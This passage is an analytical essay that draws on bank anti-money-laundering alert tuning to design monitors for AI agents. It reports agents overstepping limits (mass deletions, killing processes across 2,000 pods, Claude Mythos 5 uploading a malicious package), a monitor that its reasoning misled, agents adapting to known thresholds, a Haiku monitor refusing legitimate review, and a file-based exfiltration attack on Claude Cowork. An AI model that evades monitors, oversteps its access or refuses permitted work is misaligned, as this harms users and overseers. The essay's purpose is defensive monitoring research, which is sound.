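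But the most damaging cases may show only one signal. The agent that tried to kill processes across 2,000 pods apparently had no hostile purpose, so a monitor that looked for hostile intent would have left the case out of the top tier while the training jobs disappeared. A deceptive model that keeps its plans out of its reasoning would also escape the top tier, even though the tier was created to catch such models.

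A tier that never produces an alert is also hard to trust. OpenAI's count of zero may mean that its agents never schemed, or that the monitor can't recognize scheming. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which suggests that it catches ordinary misbehavior. But employees are unlikely to have noticed well-hidden scheming, so their reports can't show whether the monitor would catch it.

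There is a strong case for requiring both signals when an alert accuses a model of bad intent, but a weak one when harm must be stopped urgently. It would therefore be better to give each alert two labels. The first would set the speed of the response based on harm and confidence, so an irreversible action in progress could reach the highest level without any evidence of bad intent. The second would determine whether the case goes to the people who investigate models, and its highest level could reasonably require both signals. In the illustration, the first label would be critical for any unconfirmed action with a harm score of 10. The second label would probably go unused for months at a time, so the developer would have to plant realistic examples of scheming to test whether the monitor can raise it.

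## How do banks tune alert thresholds, and would it work for agents?

The severity rule in the previous section used invented cutoffs. A bank must be able to justify its cutoffs to a regulator, and it does so through scenario tuning. Staff review samples of activity on both sides of a threshold, then move the threshold if needed. Agent developers could copy most of this procedure, but sampling below the threshold is much harder for them because harmful agent actions are rare.

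### Grouping customers and setting a first threshold

Banks first divide their customers into segments, groups with similar normal activity, because a $50,000 transfer may be routine for a wholesaler but very odd for a student. *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, describes the usual steps: a bank chooses criteria such as occupation and transaction size, groups customers statistically, and then splits each group by risk rating, with stricter thresholds for riskier customers. INFORMS's *10 Principles for Better Transaction Monitoring* (2025) notes that grouping similar customers also gives the bank a more accurate base rate, so it can better judge what an alert means.

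Poor customer segmentation can leave large payments unflagged. *A Look Through the Obligation of Transaction Monitoring* (2023), from Malta's financial intelligence unit (FIAU), describes an institution that flagged customers whose transactions exceeded a set total over 14 days. The thresholds for two customers' segments were about €6 million and €4.5 million, so individual transactions of €300,000 to €1.1 million raised no alert.

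Within each segment, a bank often sets its first threshold at a percentile of past activity. In *JevRisk*, Yang and colleagues defined frequent cash deposits using the 95th percentile, which was 11 deposits. Activity above such a threshold is unusual but not necessarily suspicious. The threshold would flag about the same share of a segment full of criminals as of one with none, so the bank still has to review what it flags.

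### Testing above and below the line

In above-the-line testing, staff review existing alerts to see whether a higher threshold would lose any useful ones. In below-the-line testing, they lower the threshold in a test environment and review a sample of the extra items. If the sample includes activity the bank should have reported, the threshold may be too high, according to Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems*.

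Herhold, Overton and Hale (2017), in *Optimizing Anti-Money Laundering Transaction Monitoring Systems Using SAS® Analytical Tools*, work through an example for wire transfers. For one customer segment, they took the alerts between the 60th and 90th percentiles by amount, divided them into three bands and drew a random sample from each. Investigators then judged whether each alert was productive. Most alerts below about $155,250 were unproductive, so the consultants set the threshold there. They also suggest adding cases from below the threshold to investigators' normal queues, unmarked, so that investigators treat them like any other alert.

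A threshold like $155,250 looks more precise than a sample of cases can justify. Suppose a bank flags small businesses that wire $50,000 or more in a month, and reviewers examine 200 cases from each side of that threshold. The numbers here are invented.

| Monthly wires | Cases in the quarter | Sampled | Suspicious | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 or more | 1,200 | 200 | 24 | 12% | 8% to 17% |
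| $40,000 to $50,000 | 3,000 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.3% to 4.3% |

Lowering the threshold to $40,000 would add 3,000 reviews and find about 45 suspicious cases, or one in 67, compared with one in eight above the current threshold. The estimate of 45 is uncertain, with an interval from about 9 to 130. At 45, the extra reviews look like a poor use of reviewers' time, but at 130 the bank would be missing nearly as many suspicious cases as the 144 or so it catches. Sampling 1,000 cases below the current threshold and finding the same rate would narrow the interval to roughly 25 to 75.

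Even if none of the 200 sampled cases had been suspicious, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%, which would again mean 45 missed cases.

### Deciding where to put the line

Whether 45 suspicious cases justify 3,000 reviews depends on the cost of a miss, which banks find hard to estimate. Deloitte suggests inferring it from the thresholds a bank already accepts. For a small change in a threshold:

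cost of a miss = (change in false alarms / change in misses) × cost of a false alarm

In the example, lowering the threshold would add 2,955 false alarms and prevent 45 misses. A bank that declines to lower it is implicitly treating a miss as less than about 66 times as bad as a false alarm. Calculating this ratio makes the bank's judgment explicit and lets it check whether its other scenarios imply a similar figure, though it doesn't prove the judgment right.

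Some systems set their thresholds to reach a fixed precision, the share of alerts that are correct, but this can miss most of the transactions they are meant to catch. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), thresholds aimed for 90% precision. One model reached 89% on new data but caught only 3.3% of the target transactions. The paper's alternative is to allow a fixed number of alerts per 10,000 transactions, so the miss rate depends on how many alerts the bank is willing to review.

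Cost can also distort the testing. Deloitte warns against letting cost savings influence how staff judge the extra alerts, and U.S. Bank abandoned its below-the-line testing.

Finally, the bank writes down what it did. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) expects institutions to document each scenario's assumptions, parameters and thresholds (*Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing*, 2021). In the example, a useful record would include both samples, the intervals and the reason for keeping the threshold at $50,000, so that an independent validator could repeat the work.

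### When tuning one threshold at a time leaves a gap

Conjunctive rules have several thresholds, and testing each one separately can miss the worst gap. Suppose the bank's rule also requires payments to at least five recipients. Analysts first lower the amount threshold to $40,000 and keep the five-recipient minimum. They then restore the original amount and lower the minimum to three recipients. The table shows what they would find if they reviewed every case.

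| | 3 or 4 recipients | 5 or more recipients |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 to $50,000 | Not tested: 40 of 400 suspicious | First test: 3 of 300 suspicious |
| $50,000 or more | Second test: 3 of 300 suspicious | Already raises an alert |

In each test, only 1% of the extra cases are suspicious, so the analysts leave both thresholds alone. They never look at customers who fall slightly short on both conditions, 10% of whom are suspicious, because that would require lowering both thresholds together. With four conditions, a customer can narrowly miss one or more of them in 15 combinations, and testing one threshold at a time covers only four.

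Separate scenarios can also interact because, as Deloitte notes, two rules may target the same kind of laundering. Suppose 12 suspicious customers each trigger the same two scenarios. If the bank raises either threshold alone, the other scenario still catches all 12. But if two teams each report that their change loses nobody, and the bank makes both changes, it misses all 12. The safest check is to rerun all the rules on past data with every proposed change in place.

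### The same steps for agents

The table gives an approximate agent equivalent for each step.

| Step | Bank | Agent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Customers with similar activity and risk | Sessions with similar tasks and permissions |
| Set a first threshold | Percentile of past transactions | Percentile of monitor scores in ordinary sessions |
| Label samples | Investigators' decisions | Human review, helped by a grading model |
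| Sample below the line | Slightly smaller or fewer payments | Lower scores on each signal, including cases where only one fired |
| Document | Samples, results and reasons | The same, plus the versions of the agent and the monitor |

Grouping agents makes sense because deploying to production is normal for an agent that manages releases but strange for one that edits documentation. An agent with administrator access should also face stricter thresholds, as a high-risk bank customer does. But developers should base the groups on facts the agent can't control, such as the permissions it was given. Otherwise, an agent could get a more lenient threshold by describing its task as "maintenance".

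A grading model could help most with labeling. Deloitte built a similar model for banks that learns from past investigations and scores activity below the alert threshold as red, yellow or green. The share scored red serves as an estimate of the share that investigators would find suspicious. Deloitte tested the model only on synthetic data, and the approach relies on suspicious activity looking much the same above and below the threshold. A grading model for agents would rely on a similar assumption, and it might miss the same things as the monitor, especially if both use the same underlying model. People should therefore label a random sample of what the grader clears.

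Similarly, one bank in HKMA's review uses a model to close low-risk alerts automatically. Staff check a sample of the closed alerts, and the bank tracks the percentage closed wrongly. The second stage of Anthropic's offline monitoring is a comparable filter, and it kept two mass deletions from reaching a researcher. Sampling what such a filter discards is also a form of below-the-line testing.

The low base rate of harmful actions is a harder problem. In the invented bank, reviewers found three suspicious cases among the 200 they checked below the line. If one agent action in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 200 has only a 2% chance of containing one. A developer would have to review about 30,000 actions for a 95% chance of finding one.

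### Sampling where only one signal fired

A developer can do much better by sampling where misses are likely. In the earlier example of a million actions, a rule that required both signals missed 28 of the 100 harmful ones. They were distributed as follows:

| Signals that fired | Harmful actions missed | All actions in the group | Actions per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent only | 8 | about 19,000 | about 2,400 |
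| Action only | 18 | about 49,000 | about 2,700 |
| Neither | 2 | about 931,000 | about 465,000 |

The first two groups contain 26 of the 28 misses but less than 7% of the actions. Reviewing the rule's alerts would reveal none of these misses, because every alert passed both thresholds. Sampling actions that narrowly missed both thresholds would also overlook an agent that scored very high on one signal and zero on the other.

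The two groups need separate samples because harm missed in each requires a different fix. Suppose reviewers find that an overeager agent deleted a shared database in a session where only the action signal fired. The developer would have to lower the intent threshold or let a strong enough action signal raise an alert alone. Lowering the action threshold wouldn't help, since the action had already passed it. If only the intent signal had fired, the developer would have to lower the action threshold or let a strong enough intent signal raise an alert alone.

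One harmful action in 2,400 is still too rare for people to find by reading at random. A grading model could rank the single-signal cases, and people could then read the highest-ranked ones and a random sample of the rest. They should also read a small sample of the cases where neither signal fired, in case both signals miss some kind of harm. Finding no harm in that sample would be weak evidence that there is none, so the developer should also plant known harmful actions to see whether the monitor catches them.

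### Do launderers know the thresholds?

Tuning becomes less reliable if people learn the threshold and adjust to it. For example, Deloitte's cost calculation assumes that someone is about as likely to launder €50,010 as €50,000, which would no longer hold if criminals knew the threshold was €50,000. Banks keep their thresholds confidential, but bank employees have sometimes helped launderers, so Jensen and colleagues looked for signs of a leak at Spar Nord.

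Using the fitted curve described earlier, their measure adds any surplus of payments below the threshold to any shortfall above it:

manipulated share = (observed − expected, just below) + (expected − observed, just above)

They recalculated this on 10,000 random resamples of the data and counted a result as evidence of splitting only if at least 95% of the estimates were above zero. They tested about 50,000 payments of one type and 250,000 of another, all from 2019. Neither type met this standard. The closest result was an estimate of 0.12%, with a lower limit of −0.01%.

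The bank later retired one of the thresholds, which allowed a second test. If launderers had been staying below it, payment sizes should have changed after its removal. Jensen and colleagues compared the month before the removal with the same month a year later and found no significant difference (p = 0.26). This is weak evidence because, at 2019 volumes, each month would contain only about 4,000 payments, and a test with that many can reliably detect a change only if it affects several percent of them.

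The results are mildly reassuring that one bank's alert threshold stayed secret. They can't rule out a launderer who knows the threshold and stays far below it, because the method tests only for payments that cluster just under the threshold.

Thresholds set by law can't be kept secret. The EU, for example, has public thresholds above which firms must check one-off customers. *Consultation Paper Draft RTS under Article 199* (2026) warns that criminals can operate just below them if firms fail to identify linked transactions. Firms therefore have to add linked transactions together to protect against this.

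Agents are closer to this second situation. Auto mode's default rules are public, so a later model may have read them in training. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent also receives a reason and can try again. Developers should therefore choose thresholds that still work if an agent knows the rules. They can still keep some details private, such as the score at which a later review flags a session.

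A developer could also adapt the Danish test, for instance by checking whether agents delete files in batches of 49 suspiciously often when the limit is 50. An agent may do this innocently, by retrying with a smaller batch after a refusal. Counting only what agents do before their first refusal would mostly exclude these cases.

### Look-back windows and long agent runs

To catch split payments, a scenario adds up activity over a look-back window. Herhold and colleagues give the example of a rule that flags customers who wire more than $45,000 in a calendar month. Someone who sends $40,000 on January 31 and another $40,000 on February 1 would stay under the limit in both months. A rolling 30-day window would catch this. But a patient launderer can space payments further apart than any window covers, and a longer window also includes more innocent payments.

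For a monitor that reads an agent's transcript, the window is the amount of the transcript it reads. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found that monitors become less accurate as the transcript grows. It used a simulated task in which an agent reads a user's emails to find out how much she owes her friends, then pays them. In some runs, the agent did something wrong, such as paying a misspelled address, paying the wrong person or spending from a forbidden budget. In other runs, it split a prohibited $9,500 transfer into three payments of $3,100, with harmless messages in between.

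The monitors were seven Claude models that rated each run's suspiciousness from 1 to 5. The researchers padded some runs with irrelevant email and file searches until they exceeded 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). In these long runs, harmful and harmless runs had almost the same average scores, and harmless runs sometimes scored higher. Haiku 4.5, a small model, refused to judge the split payments in every run of up to 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the question for a request to help with money laundering.

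The researchers then split the work between two models. The first extracted the relevant facts from the full transcript into a ledger, without judging them. The second read only the ledger and scored it against specific rules. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this restored a gap of more than 1.5 points between the scores of harmful and harmless runs for most kinds of violation, even in the longest runs. It also stopped the refusals. But the ledger sometimes described split payments so neutrally that the second model missed the danger. The weakest model, Haiku 3.5, also gained little on the harder tasks.

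The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the ledger itself. The ordinary monitor's instructions said "Actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious," although several of the violations were actions the user had not authorized. The ledger version had a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, so it was told what to look for. The gap between average scores also doesn't show the miss rate at any particular threshold.

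The idea is still useful, and ordinary software could do part of the work, such as adding up three payments of $3,100, without a language model. Yang and colleagues had code calculate each bank customer's totals because their model became less accurate when it did the sums itself. For an agent, code could keep running totals of money sent, files deleted and credentials obtained, while a model records limits the user set in conversation.

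Unlike a bank's window, such a ledger need not expire at the end of the month. It could continue across sessions and include sub-agents, so that an agent couldn't reset its totals by starting again or delegating. However, the second model can't judge anything the ledger leaves out, so developers would need to compare a sample of clean ledgers with the original transcripts.

### Retuning for a new model

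According to the HKMA, banks in Hong Kong generally review their monitoring every 12 to 24 months, and some also review it after events such as a surge in alerts or a product launch. An agent developer may replace its model several times in that period. Each replacement changes how all the agents using that model behave at once, as if a bank had replaced all its customers overnight.

Before switching models, the developer can run the old and new models on the same tasks with the same monitor and thresholds. Suppose the alert rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. The new model may behave better, or its reasoning may be harder to monitor, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra. To tell which, the developer needs labeled samples from below the alert thresholds for both models. It should avoid replacing the monitor at the same time, because then it couldn't tell which change had affected the alerts.

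Setting a new percentile threshold immediately would hide the difference between the old and new models. A threshold at the new model's 99th percentile flags about 1% of its actions by definition, even if it causes twice as much harm as the old model. The developer should therefore keep the old threshold until it has compared the two models.

There may also be too little early data for a reliable percentile. Yang and colleagues recalculated their bank thresholds from random groups of 1,000 customers. The threshold for frequent cash deposits varied from 9 to 12, and a typical group's thresholds changed the flags of 274 of 4,000 test customers. Thresholds from a typical group of 10,000 changed none. For an agent, a 99th percentile based on 1,000 sessions depends on only about ten of them.

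Under draft guidelines that the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) published in June 2026, firms that materially change their monitoring logic or methods should follow a documented transition and validation framework, according to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*. Abbott Pugh's *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* (2026) reports that AMLA published the final guidelines on December 2, 2026. An agent developer could run its old and new thresholds side by side for a few weeks and have people review the cases where only one raises an alert.

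## How does reviewer workload affect what gets missed?

Lowering the alert threshold catches more only if reviewers have time for the extra alerts. Two large US banks had too few reviewers and responded by limiting what their monitoring could flag. Agent developers may be tempted to do the same. People who approve an agent's actions one by one also seem to become less attentive as the number of requests grows.

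### How much work does an alert create?

*Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, gives the most direct count of false bank alerts. In 2017, 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every 25 alerts. The ratio is approximate because a bank may combine several alerts into one report, and some reports begin with a referral from branch staff.

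Other figures are similar, though some are second-hand. Gerlings and Constantiou took their estimate of over 90% false alerts from a 2020 paper by Han and colleagues, not from the bank they studied. An opinion piece in American Banker cites a survey of mid-size banks in which 8.9% of alerts warranted investigation and 2.8% still looked suspicious afterward. The Bank Policy Institute also calculated that banks reported 42% of the alerts they had turned into cases, according to the law firm Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020). Combined with the 4%, this implies that large banks open a case on about one alert in ten, close to the 8.9% at mid-size banks.

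In these figures, an alert counts as false if the bank did not report it. Some of those alerts may have involved laundering, and some of the reported activity was probably innocent.

Estimates of review time differ more than tenfold, mostly because they count different work. FinCEN's official estimate is 1.98 hours per report. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) got 21.41 hours by asking 15 large banks to divide the yearly working hours of everyone who handles alerts, investigations and reports by the number of reports filed. In a later letter, the Bank Policy Institute (2024) objected that FinCEN leaves out reviewing alerts and turning them into cases. America's Credit Unions (2024), another trade group, estimates about four hours. Both groups were arguing that FinCEN underestimates the burden, so they had a reason to estimate high.

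The 21.41 hours include time spent on alerts that did not lead to a report. At 25 alerts per report, that is about 51 minutes per alert. This average is rough because it combines alert counts from 2017 with later staffing figures, and most alerts probably take far less time than the few that become investigations. Banks and similar institutions filed 2.6 million reports in fiscal 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Even at four hours per report, that many would occupy about 5,000 people for a year. At 21.41 hours, they would occupy about 28,000.

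### U.S. Bank's cap on alerts

U.S. Bank avoided much of this work by setting its monitoring software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month from at least 2009 until 2014 (FinCEN, *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty*, 2018). The bank ran 22 scenarios and capped alerts from the six that produced the most. In 2012 it had more than $340 billion in assets and only 30 investigators.

A second restriction made the shortage less visible. If an account had triggered an alert in the past 90 days, the software did not raise another, however suspicious the new activity was. A review of just three scenarios in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,900 alerts that would have been productive.

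The bank knew what it was missing because it had done below-the-line testing, which samples transactions that fall below the alert thresholds, since 2007. In November 2011, its staff concluded that half of the transactions sampled over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report. The share was regularly above 25% and sometimes as high as 80%, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. Employees asked for lower thresholds and more staff, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012.

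Managers had known about the problem for years. In December 2009, the head of the anti-money-laundering program warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and that a regulator could argue the test results showed a need for more alerts. Bank officials then hid the caps from the regulator. In 2013, the chief compliance officer removed references to alert caps from a presentation employees had prepared for the chief executive.

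The bank later reviewed six months of past activity without the restrictions, which produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 more suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every 11 alerts. That is twice the average rate in the Bank Policy Institute's survey, even though the bank had chosen not to generate these alerts. The rate is well below the 50% from the earlier tests, probably because those tests sampled only activity just under the caps, while the later review also covered other gaps, such as money transfers by non-customers.

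Reviewing the extra alerts would have taken roughly 20 more full-time staff if each alert took 51 minutes, or 45 if each report took 21.41 hours. In 2018, the bank's parent company agreed to pay $528 million, and the bank agreed to pay FinCEN another $70 million. FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations.

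### TD Bank's unmonitored payments

TD Bank's monitoring had a larger gap. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* It left out most checks and all domestic electronic transfers through the main US clearing network. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. In 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. Under the plea agreements, it and its parent company agreed to pay $1.8 billion.

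FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes how TD Bank's spending limits affected its monitoring. The bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account. Senior compliance staff listed keeping the program within a "flat cost paradigm" among their accomplishments. By 2018, the bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. The following year, when a senior executive raised concerns about resources, the global head of anti-money-laundering responded in part by looking for ways to make reviews less rigorous.

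The same pressure influenced which rules the bank would accept. After an internal audit found that some high-risk countries were missing from the relevant scenarios, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false alerts, so staff could remove countries from the list but not add any. In the cash machine scenarios, adding every high-risk country would have raised monthly alerts by more than 250%.

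Some rules were badly matched to what they monitored. TD Bank monitored Zelle, a service for small payments between individuals, with a rule designed for wire transfers. The rule flagged an account that received at least $10,000 in five business days. But a Zelle customer could send only $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days, so a single sender could trigger the rule only by sending the full 30-day limit within five business days. The bank considered adding Zelle to some existing rules against terrorist financing but dropped the idea because it would have created too many alerts.

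Under U.S. Bank's caps, staff could still sample activity just below the threshold. But testing near a threshold can't find unmonitored payments, because they never receive a score. To find this kind of gap, a bank has to list every type of transaction it handles and check which scenarios cover each one. TD Bank found much of its gap in 2023, when it compared its coverage with that of a new system. An agent developer can similarly list its tools, sub-agents and test environments, then check that the records from each one reach a monitor.

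### When is an alert worth reviewing?

Neither bank needed to review everything. A review is worth its cost if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. Let p be the chance that the alert is harmful, L the loss if it is, e the chance that a review prevents the loss, and c the cost of the review. The average loss prevented is p × e × L, so the review is worthwhile when

p > c / (L × e)

Suppose a review costs $20, the loss would be $10,000, and a review prevents it 80% of the time. Reviewing then breaks even at a precision of 20 / (10,000 × 0.8), or 0.25%, which means 399 out of 400 alerts are false. A precision of 2% or 4%, though low, is well above that threshold.

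The line moves with the stakes, which is one reason to sort alerts by severity. For a database worth $200,000, it falls to about one in 8,000. It also depends on timing. If a review takes place after an agent has deleted something, and there is only a 5% chance of recovering it, the line for a $10,000 loss rises to 4%. (A late review may still be worth more than this suggests, because it can stop the agent from doing the same thing again.)

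The rule applies to each alert separately, so reviewers can waste a lot of work even when the average is good. The invented example below uses the same costs and sorts a developer's weekly alerts by their chance of harm.

| Chance of harm | Alerts per week | Harmful alerts expected | Cost of reviewing all | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | $400 | $16,000 |
| 2% | 80 | 1.6 | $1,600 | $12,800 |
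| 0.5% | 400 | 2 | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 2 | $40,000 | $16,000 |

Only the first three of the four groups are worth reviewing. Reviewing all 2,500 alerts would still prevent more loss than it cost, but only because the net savings from the first three groups would exceed the net cost of reviewing the fourth.

### The price of a miss under a fixed cap

Suppose the developer has time for only 50 reviews a week, about as many transcripts as Anthropic's researchers read in their internal monitoring. Reviewers would get through the first group and 30 alerts from the second. They would skip 450 alerts worth reviewing, including three harmful ones. Reviewing those 450 would cost $9,000 and prevent $24,000 in losses.

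A cap therefore implies a dollar value for a miss, even if nobody has chosen one. The next alert in the queue has a 2% chance of being harmful, so skipping it makes sense only if a miss would cost less than c / (p × e) = 20 / (0.02 × 0.8) = $1,250. The developer believes a miss costs $10,000 but is acting as if it costs less than an eighth of that.

The implied cost of a miss also changes as the agents do more work. If traffic triples and the cap stays at 50, the first group alone will have 60 alerts. Reviewers will begin skipping alerts with a 10% chance of harm, which implies that a miss costs less than $250. In the first three groups, they will skip about 12 harmful alerts a week, up from three. A budget of alerts per 10,000 actions, like the one proposed for Rwandan mobile money, would at least grow with the traffic.

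The same calculation suggests that U.S. Bank reviewed too few alerts. If a review costs $20 and has an 80% chance of helping, skipping cases with a 50% chance of being reportable makes sense only if missing a reportable one costs less than $50. At $200 per review, the threshold would be $500. The 1,528 reports that the bank filed late because it had suppressed alerts covered $318 million, or about $208,000 each. The amount in a report is not the same as the harm done, but the gap between $500 and $208,000 is too large for that to explain.

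A cap on alerts can be reasonable for a week or two. A developer can't hire and train reviewers overnight, and until it does, reviewing one alert means leaving another unread. But someone should estimate how many of the skipped alerts are harmful, record that number, and decide whether to accept missing that many. U.S. Bank stopped the testing that supplied such an estimate.

### Do reviewers stay alert?

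The cost rule treats each review as equally good, but reviewers may become less careful as alerts accumulate. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers offers some evidence of this. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but Anthropic reports that their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more permission prompts. Auto mode's classifier stopped 89%, and its rate did not change with the length of the session.

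Anthropic describes the testers as professionals. The research vendor recruited them for a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Nothing harmful ran when they approved the dangerous command. Anthropic commissioned the study and used it to justify making its own product the default, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

The decline from 17% to 5% is also less certain than the overall result. Anthropic did not report how many testers saw the command that late. Those who did may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start. If so, the drop would partly reflect which testers got that far rather than fatigue.

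If fatigue explains the drop, sending a reviewer more alerts makes every review worse. Suppose a session has 60 prompts, one of them dangerous, and a person who sees all 60 stops the dangerous one 5% of the time. A classifier that passes on only the riskiest few might miss 11% of the dangerous commands, but a fresh reviewer would stop 17% of the rest. The combined rate is 0.89 × 0.17, or about 15%, which is three times as high as before but far below the 89% that the classifier could stop by blocking the commands itself. Asking a person to confirm an obvious danger, instead of blocking it automatically, may therefore make an agent less safe, unless the person has a reason to look closely.

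When reviews are less effective, an alert also needs a higher probability of harm to be worth reviewing. In the $10,000 example, the minimum probability rises from 0.25% to about 1.5% if the reviewer stops only 13.6% of the harm, and to 4% if the reviewer stops only 5%.

Users who tire of prompts can also turn them off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that difference surely reflects how often people want to change a plan, but it also suggests they pay attention when decisions are fewer and larger.

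One remedy is to give people fewer decisions. Claude Code's sandbox, which lets the agent work freely inside the project folder and denies network access by default, reduced permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. A sandbox also limits the loss from a mistake. If it reduced the loss in the example to $500, only alerts with at least a 5% chance of harm would be worth a $20 review.

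Containment also has gaps. In another Anthropic product, Claude Cowork, the sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product needs them. An attacker could therefore use a malicious file to get the agent to upload a user's files to the attacker's account there. Anthropic has since closed this route.

### Closing alerts automatically

The European bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied tried to reduce its workload with a machine-learning model that gave alerts from some of the simpler scenarios a risk score from 1 to 100. In one version, the bank automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts, and a dedicated team checked the closures. This cut investigators' workload by about 20%.

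The saving is useful, but it hardly changes the investigator's work. Out of 1,000 alerts at the average large US bank, about 40 lead to a report. If a model closed 200 of the others and none of those 40, precision would rise only from 4% to 5%. An investigator would still close 19 alerts for each one that led to a report. To raise precision to 20%, the model would have to close 800 of the 960 false alerts without closing any of the 40.

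Part of the workload problem was timing. Alerts arrived in monthly batches, and one investigator described the risk of having too many people for the first 10 to 12 days and nothing for them to do afterward. Closing alerts automatically reduced the peak, but spreading alerts more evenly over the month might have achieved some of the same benefit without closing any.

An investigator who closes an alert adds a comment explaining why. A model that closes one automatically leaves only a score, which is of little help to an auditor who later asks why the bank ignored a customer. A language model could write an explanation for each alert it closes, but a reviewer would still have to check some of those explanations against the evidence.

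In the second version, the bank used the scores only to decide which alerts to handle first, not to close any. Staff who planned the work found this valuable. But investigators could also see the scores, and one said that a high-priority label "influences me quite a bit." If reviewers look only briefly at alerts with low scores, they are no longer an independent check on the model. A developer could use scores to order the queue but hide them from each reviewer until they have recorded a first judgment. This would also make the reviewers' decisions better data for tuning.

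### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Developers can use a model to review far more than people could read. After Anthropic disclosed the three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems, it searched about 481 million transcripts for others. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

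Reviewing the 9.2 million items at 51 minutes each would have taken people about 3,900 working years. Under the cost rule, it can be reasonable to have a model check items this unlikely to reveal a problem. If a model's review cost 20 cents and worked as well as a person's, a $10,000 loss would justify a review when its chance was as low as one in 40,000, rather than one in 400.

The wider search was necessary partly because an earlier one was incomplete. Anthropic had first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. That scan left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company found them in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. As at TD Bank, the monitor missed activity because it never received the records.

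The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it would catch others. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. These four also resembled one another, since they all came from tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic also knew what they looked like before it designed the search.

The first stage discarded about 472 million transcripts, including any harmful ones that showed no sign of internet access. Random sampling can only partly make up for this. If reviewers read 3,000 of the discarded transcripts, chosen at random, and found nothing harmful, as many as 0.1% of the total (about 470,000) could still plausibly contain something harmful.

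An agent's reasoning can also mislead a model that filters alerts. Anthropic tested its newer offline monitors, which read the chain of thought, on the original three incidents. They caught two but missed the one that most concerned the company, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Auto mode's classifier, which doesn't see the reasoning, would have blocked two of the three. The missed incident is a reason not to let innocent-looking reasoning cancel an alert about an action.

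## What must banks show about their monitoring, and what would match it for agents?

Banks have to give examiners and independent testers evidence that their monitoring is soundly designed and works as claimed. The independent check of that evidence is called validation, and the US rules for it changed a great deal in 2026. The new federal text leaves out the kinds of monitor that AI developers mostly use. Developers publish some comparable evidence about their agent monitors, but GovAI concluded that outsiders can't yet use it to judge how well the monitoring works.

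### Validation under the 2011 guidance

For fifteen years, US banks validated their models under guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in April 2011. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, lists three core parts of validation. For a scenario that flags small businesses wiring $50,000 or more in a month, they would work roughly like this:

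- Conceptual soundness: the bank explains which kind of laundering the scenario should catch, why it applies to small businesses and where the $50,000 comes from.
- Ongoing monitoring: the bank checks whether the scenario still works after its customers, products or data have changed.
- Outcomes analysis: the bank compares the scenario's alerts with what actually happened.

Outcomes analysis is the hardest of these for money laundering. A lender eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but a bank gets little such feedback on laundering. It has to compare a scenario's results with its investigators' decisions instead, including those on samples from below the alert threshold. If the investigators overlook the same laundering as the scenario, the comparison won't reveal it.

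The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who can get a model changed. This depended on the critics' incentives, competence and influence, so the 2011 text went into detail about separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge a model's developers. U.S. Bank's staff, for example, were competent critics of its alert caps but had too little influence to get them lifted.

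In 2021 the agencies added a statement on how this applies to anti-money-laundering systems. It covered how to categorize these systems, avoid duplicate testing and make updates quickly.

### What changed in April 2026

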